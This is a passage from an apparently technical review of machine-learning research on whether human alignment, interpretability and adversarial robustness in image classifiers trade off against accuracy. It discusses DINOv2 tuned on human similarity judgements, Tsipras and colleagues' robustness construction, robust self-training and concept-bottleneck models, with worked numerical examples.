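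H measures how few pixels are active but ignores whether they are close together. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since maps with a few connected areas compress better. Models with more compressible maps tended to have higher interpretability scores, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's response was and how well people understood it. This does not necessarily conflict with the strong correlation later found across six models, because the earlier analysis compared individual units, while the later one compares model averages and uses features from autoencoders. That correlation may not hold for individual features, however.

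Coarse alignment also correlated strongly with the interpretability scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that people find a feature easier to understand when it groups things into the broad categories that people use. They cite a 2020 study that supports part of this idea, in which Hebart and colleagues fitted a statistical model to human odd-one-out choices. People could name the model's dimensions and place new images along them. But those dimensions came from human choices, so the study does not show that a vision network trained to match the choices would have equally clear features.

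The evidence that coarse alignment predicts interpretability is also weaker than the reported correlation suggests. The paper calls its coefficients Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. Recalculating from the published scores shows that the 0.84 between coarse alignment and localizability is a Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the differences. The Spearman correlation is 0.77, which is not significant with six models. The Spearman correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability is almost as strong, at −0.75. If CLIP and DINOv3, which differ by 0.1 points of localizability, swapped places, these values would shrink to 0.60 and −0.55. These results give little reason to call coarse alignment a predictor of interpretability and accuracy irrelevant.

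Locality and coarse alignment may also go together in these models, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge, so the data cannot separate their effects.

The weak correlations for fine alignment and shared image regions are just as uncertain. The models' NIGHTS scores lie between 83.5% and 87.8%, which leaves little variation that could explain differences in interpretability. The study also did not include a network trained on human importance maps, such as those of Fel and colleagues. Its results suggest that ordinary models that use the same regions as people are not much easier to understand, but training a network to use those regions could still help.

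### DINOv2 before and after alignment

The workshop paper *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on NIGHTS, and included DINOv3 as a second unaligned model. It used the pointing task, with 119 participants after quality checks.

| Model | Fine alignment, NIGHTS (%) | Localizability (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
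| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Aligned DINOv2 | 95.5 | 86.8 | 77.0 |

Alignment raised DINOv2's median localizability by 15.6 points, more than half the distance to a perfect score. The aligned version was significantly easier to understand than either of the other models, which did not differ significantly from each other. The paper gives no standardised effect size, but its test statistic, F(2, 3713.8) = 74.09, suggests that the choice of model accounts for roughly (2 × 74.09) / (2 × 74.09 + 3713.8), or 4%, of the variation in scores after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. Scores on individual trials still varied a great deal for other reasons.

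This result seems to contradict the negative correlation between NIGHTS scores and localizability across the six transformers. The comparison of DINOv2 with its aligned version is better evidence about what this kind of alignment does, because the six transformers also differ in training data and method, and none scores close to the aligned version's 95.5% on NIGHTS.

The aligned features also looked more local and seemed to depend less on the rest of the scene. This would explain why people could locate them more easily, and it agrees with the correlation between locality and interpretability in the six transformers. However, the researchers judged the change by eye and did not report a measure of locality for the aligned model.

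The improvement came with a seven-point loss of ImageNet accuracy. Sundaram and colleagues had already found that tuning on NIGHTS usually makes models worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Colin, Oliver and Serre suggest that increased locality could explain the loss, since a model that ignores the scene loses useful evidence about the object. If so, the same change made the features easier to understand and the classifier less accurate. However, locality may not have to reduce accuracy, since DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features and its accuracy matches DINOv2's.

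It is also unclear whether the human judgements caused the improvement. The study had no control version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on the same images with shuffled judgements, so extra training of any kind might have made the features more local. Participants only pointed, so the experiment does not show whether they could say what the aligned features represent. The researchers describe these features as less visually rich, so some of the improvement could come from simpler features that are easy to find but reveal less about how the model recognises objects.

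For this model and this task, the experiment suggests that alignment makes a model easier to understand, though it also lowered accuracy considerably. The conference abstract's title is about the same question, but the abstract compares only the six existing transformers and reports the same localizability results as the longer study, so it is not a second test of an aligned model.

None of these experiments included AligNet, which trains models on simulated odd-one-out judgements. Testing it would be particularly useful because it greatly increased coarse alignment and improved one-shot accuracy in most comparisons. If people also understood its features better than the original model's, that would be much stronger evidence that coarse alignment helps than a correlation across six models. It would also show that the gain doesn't require the loss of accuracy seen with NIGHTS.

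## Are the trade-offs fundamental?

Tuning DINOv2 on human similarity judgements made its features easier to locate but lowered its accuracy by seven points, and adversarially trained networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones. Such losses could be unavoidable for any model because of the task or the way a property is defined, or they could come from current data, architectures and training methods. Showing that they are unavoidable requires a proof whose assumptions hold for real images, and a single model that does well on both properties would refute that claim. Researchers can test whether current methods are responsible by changing one ingredient, such as the amount of data, and checking whether the loss shrinks.

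### A problem in which robustness must reduce accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which high accuracy rules out high adversarial robustness. Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other, weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1. With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03.

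A single weak feature predicts the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01. The average is then typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η. For an example labelled +1, subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that averages the weak features gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The first feature is either 1 or −1, so the attack cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

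No classifier can combine the two kinds of feature to get the best of both. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would naturally have under the opposite label. When they conflict with the first feature, a classifier therefore cannot tell whether the first feature is naturally wrong, as in 5% of ordinary examples, or the attacker has shifted the weak ones. Let v be the share of these conflicts in which the classifier follows the first feature, and u the share of the remaining cases in which it answers against both kinds of feature. Then

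ordinary error = 0.95u + 0.05v

accuracy under attack = 0.05u + 0.95v

Accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error, because 0.95 is 19 times 0.05 and the u term only loosens the bound. A classifier with 1% ordinary error is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack.

| Ordinary accuracy (%) | Highest possible accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 99 | 19 |
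| 98 | 38 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 95 | 95 |

Unlimited data and larger networks would not change these numbers, because the attacked examples look just like natural examples with the other label. Any rule for handling the attack therefore also changes the answers to natural examples.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not be fundamental for invisible perturbations of photographs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recounts an objection by Stutz and colleagues, who distinguish perturbed images that still belong among natural images from those that do not. If a perturbed dog photograph has a pattern of noise that no natural photograph has, a classifier can learn to label it a dog without changing how it labels any natural photograph.

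### Are image categories far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that image categories are too far apart for accuracy and robustness to conflict. For every training and test image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image from another category. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into a few broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

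| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the smallest distance between images from different categories is more than twice the size of the attack, so an attacker cannot turn two such images into the same image.

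Yang and colleagues then prove that this separation is enough for a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each category and chooses the closest category. Suppose all possible CIFAR-10 images were at least 0.212 from any image of another category. A natural dog image would be at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 0.212 from everything else. After an attack of size 0.031, it would be at most 0.031 from the dogs and at least 0.181 from everything else, so the classifier would still label it a dog.

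The proof is correct, but the measurements do not show that its assumption holds. The proof requires separation between all images that could occur, whereas Yang and colleagues measured finite samples. They acknowledge this difference, but it matters more than their discussion suggests, because a sample from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test even though the trade-off in that problem is unavoidable. With 10,000 noisy features, any two examples almost certainly differ a lot in at least one. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the size of the attack. Large distances in a sample are normal when each example has thousands of features, so they are weak evidence about whether the categories overlap.

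The classifier in the proof is also defined using every possible member of each category. A real classifier has only its training images, and a new dog photograph may be closer in pixel values to a training photograph of a horse than to any training photograph of a dog. The proof therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the categories are separated, but not that anyone could learn one from the available data.

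Human vision is better evidence that such a classifier can exist. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that attacks are usually too small for people to see, so people are already robust and accurate classifiers. This argument works only up to human accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues note that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, a model could match people on both accuracy and robustness and still have to give up robustness to exceed human accuracy.

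### Does the cost come from limited data?

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the limited number of training examples. Their argument applies even when a perfectly robust and accurate model exists and every perturbed training example has the correct label. In one of their examples, a linear model predicts a number from three features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example has features (0, 0, 1), so the correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong by 1 and the second is correct.

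Adding a second example with the values (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, also 1, means the first two weights must add up to 1. The smallest solution is then (0.5, 0.5, 1), in which the first two weights are each wrong by 0.5. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first in new data, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. The extra example is correct but makes the predictions worse, because the method spreads the new information over both features. A third example with the values (1, −1, 0) would remove the error completely, so the worse predictions come from having too little data.

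Results from real networks fit this account. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and about 93% under attack. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The architecture could evidently represent a function that is accurate and robust on the training images, but that function generalised poorly to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

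Dropout, a standard method for improving generalisation, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output under attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. An undefended network with dropout reached 96.7% ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the ordinary accuracy of every robust method but slightly lowered the robustness of two of them.

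The evidence on dataset size is more mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy with few training images and lower it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues later found that it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy less as the number of images grew. These findings could both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues of a simple model in which the accuracy lost by training against a weak attack first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. When the attack is strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

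Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled images. They prove that this removes the trade-off in noise-free linear regression. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks of 8/255.

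| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The unlabelled images also help the ordinary network, so the fair comparison for robust self-training is the 96.4% accuracy that the ordinary network reaches with them. With the same architecture and attack, the accuracy gap between the ordinary and robust networks fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. A limit on every possible model cannot explain the 3.3 points that disappeared, and the experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap more data would close.

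The effect of robustness training on accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations and shifts, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Newer theory

Recent proofs show that the answer depends on the details of the problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers two categories whose features follow normal distributions that differ only in their averages. Although the categories overlap, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust if the categories are equally common and the attack is smaller than half the distance between the averages.

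A trade-off between accuracy and robustness appears when one category is rarer than the other. Suppose the rare category makes up 10% of examples and there is one feature. Its average is 2 for the rare category and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The most accurate classifier chooses the rare category when the feature is above 0.55. Against attacks of size 1, the best cut-off is 1.10. Moving the cut-off lowers ordinary accuracy from 98.8% to 98.1% and raises accuracy under attack from 91.3% to 93.0%. This loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable, but it is far smaller than in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

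*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies another family of problems with normally distributed features. It proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, so limited data cannot explain every trade-off.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for classifiers of unrestricted complexity. It limits how far the best robust classifier's boundary between two categories can be from the most accurate classifier's boundary. The distance is at most proportional to the size of the attack, ε, if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if that boundary has corners. Robustness to a weak enough attack therefore requires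 only a small shift of the boundary.

The result offers little assurance about actual images. It limits how far the boundary moves, not how many images change category as a result, and the limit grows with the number of features. For a smooth boundary, the limit is proportional to both the attack size ε and the number of features, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. With attacks of 8/255, the limit would be about 96 times the remaining constant, while no two images can differ by more than 1 in any pixel. The version for finite data assumes at least (1/ε)^(1.5 × 3,072) training images, or roughly 10^6,900. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover that case.

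The proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers when they contrast it with their own work. The two results are still compatible, because Morris and colleagues assume features that vary continuously, while the reliable feature in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed takes only two values.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that the number of examples needed to guarantee learning on any data distribution is the same for robust and ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. Their method trains many robust models on random halves of the data and combines their votes. The limited-data explanation could still hold, because ordinary learning on a particular dataset may need far fewer examples than the worst case, while robust learning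 may not. They note that other researchers have proved that robust learning needs more examples for specific distributions. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee also compares the learner with the most robust model in a given class, without establishing that model's ordinary accuracy.

None of these proofs establishes a trade-off for photographs. The experiments show that better data and training reduce the accuracy lost in making a model robust, but have not eliminated that loss at the usual attack sizes. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel matched with an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture, only two were more accurate than their match, each by about 0.4 points.

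### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

The simplest argument for a conflict between interpretability and accuracy is mathematical. Here, a model counts as interpretable if it belongs to a restricted class whose workings people can follow, such as short lists of rules. Every model in the restricted class also belongs to the class of all models, so

best accuracy of any interpretable model ≤ best accuracy of any model.

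This inequality holds, but the two sides can be equal, and the argument doesn't establish how large any difference is. It also concerns the best model that exists, while training on limited data finds a different one. Restricting a model to be interpretable can stop it from fitting accidents of the data, and it will then be more accurate on new images than an unrestricted model.

The best-known reply is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). Rudin argues that a dataset often permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. If a million models came within half a percentage point of the best accuracy and one in 10,000 were interpretable, 100 would be interpretable. The argument fails if interpretable models are much rarer among the most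 accurate models, so it has to be tested in each field. It is most convincing for tables of meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age and medical history. A single pixel means very little, so an interpretable vision model first has to compute features that people can name.

Concept-bottleneck models make predictions in two steps. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and another predicts the species from these concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compared them with ordinary networks. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the ordinary network was right about 82% of the time. The concept model reached about 80% when both parts were trained together and 76% when they were trained separately. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the concept models did at least as well as the ordinary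 one.

The results for birds illustrate a limit on accuracy. If two equally common species have the same values for every concept on the list, no model given only those values can tell them apart more than half the time. This limit comes from the choice of concepts, so adding one that separates the two species removes it. The X-ray results show that using a well-chosen list may not reduce accuracy.

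Joint training may also have recovered accuracy by making the model less interpretable. If the first part gives one species a score of 0.81 for "red wing" and another 0.84, the second part can use the difference to identify the species, even though both scores mean "probably red" to a person. Such hidden information might explain part of the gap between 76% and 80%.

The evidence from other vision models is mixed. In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, B-cos networks, whose design makes their decisions easier to explain, were about two points less accurate than standard versions. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 have almost the same accuracy, yet people locate DINOv3's features considerably better, and Rudin's argument depends on this kind of variation. The seven points that DINOv2 lost after tuning on human judgements result from one method, and another might achieve the same interpretability with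 a smaller loss. To prove a general limit, researchers would have to show that the most accurate decisions depend on information that people cannot follow in any form, which no experiment described here comes close to doing.

### Why would human-like models be less accurate?

For human alignment and accuracy, there are three main explanations, and each predicts something different on new data.

Models may use valid cues that people do not. Fine texture, for example, might help distinguish two kinds of fabric in any photograph, even if people judge by the cut of the garment. A model that gives up this cue would then be less accurate on new photographs as well as on the benchmark. The weak features that Tsipras and colleagues describe are valid in this sense because they predict the label on new examples, although an attacker can reverse them.

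Alternatively, models may exploit shortcuts that work only in a particular dataset. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a car's body is a reliable cue for recognising it, while a highway in the background works only as long as cars appear on highways. Suppose 95% of the cars in a benchmark are on roads and no other objects are. A model that relies only on roads will find 95% of the cars, and one that relies on the car body might find 90%. If only half the cars in a new collection are on roads, the first model will find 50% and the second will still find 90%. Making the model more human-like would lower its benchmark score by five points and raise its score on the new images by 40.

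Third, the human judgements may omit information the task needs. If people sort objects only into animals, tools and food, their judgements contain no information about dog breeds, and a model fitted too closely to those judgements may lose what it had learned about breeds. In that case, the loss of accuracy should appear mainly in distinctions the judgements leave out, and it should disappear if researchers add those distinctions or preserve the ones the model already makes.

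| Explanation | Effect of alignment on new images from the same source | Effect when incidental cues are reversed | Effect of adding the missing distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid cues that people do not use | Accuracy falls | Accuracy does not rise | Little change |
| Shortcuts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Incomplete human judgements | Accuracy falls on the omitted distinctions | Accuracy still falls on those distinctions | The loss disappears |

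An ordinary test set usually comes from the same source as the training images, so it cannot distinguish valid cues from shortcuts.

For similarity, there is strong evidence that the trade-off comes from incomplete human judgements. Naively fitting CLIP to the THINGS judgements lowered its few-shot accuracy by up to 20 points, but gLocal used the same judgements while preserving the model's own distinctions and avoided the loss. Tuning on judgements about layout and pose also made models worse at naming pet breeds, which those judgements do not cover.

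In an experiment by Wolff and colleagues, blurring made a classifier's errors more human-like but lowered its accuracy by six points, probably because it removed valid cues. The accuracy was measured on altered images, where giving up shortcuts in the original photographs should have helped. The model could not learn anything from the blur, so the experiment is a good test of what fine detail contributes.

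The cause is less clear for image regions. Linsley and colleagues found that accurate networks relied on features such as watermarks, which suggests shortcuts. But the harmonizer raised both agreement with human regions and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and neither valid cues nor shortcuts would explain this. The networks were apparently not making full use of the available evidence, so the human maps (or the rest of the training recipe) improved them. A more decisive experiment would train networks with either correct or shuffled human maps, then test them on ordinary photographs and on photographs with swapped backgrounds. If the correct maps lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs and raised it on the swapped ones, shortcuts would be the likely cause.

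### Limits that follow from the measure

Some measures of alignment conflict with accuracy by definition. If most people name the wrong object in 10% of images, a model cannot both agree with them and be correct on those images. A model with 98% accuracy can therefore match the majority on at most 92% of images, and a perfect model on 90%. Error consistency is also capped for models that are more accurate than people. These limits apply to every possible model, but they arise only because a model cannot both correct a human mistake and copy it.

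Agreement with human similarity judgements has no such limit if a model can keep extra information in its representation. For example, one could multiply every entry in a very accurate classifier's representation by 0.01 and add a second set of entries that reproduces human similarity judgements. The original entries would then contribute a ten-thousandth of their former amount to squared distances, so the second set would determine which images count as similar. No information would be lost, because a linear classifier could multiply its weights on the original entries by 100 and give the same answers as before.

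In practice, this construction would make it harder to learn from few examples, as the naive transform did. It would also satisfy the similarity measure without making the model's decisions more human-like. A trade-off might still exist for models whose decisions have to depend on the human-like part of the representation. Researchers could test this by training the final classifier on that part alone and adding human judgements about finer and finer distinctions. If accuracy stopped improving well below that of the original model, even with plentiful judgements and several architectures, that would make a serious case for a limit in what human similarity judgements can convey.
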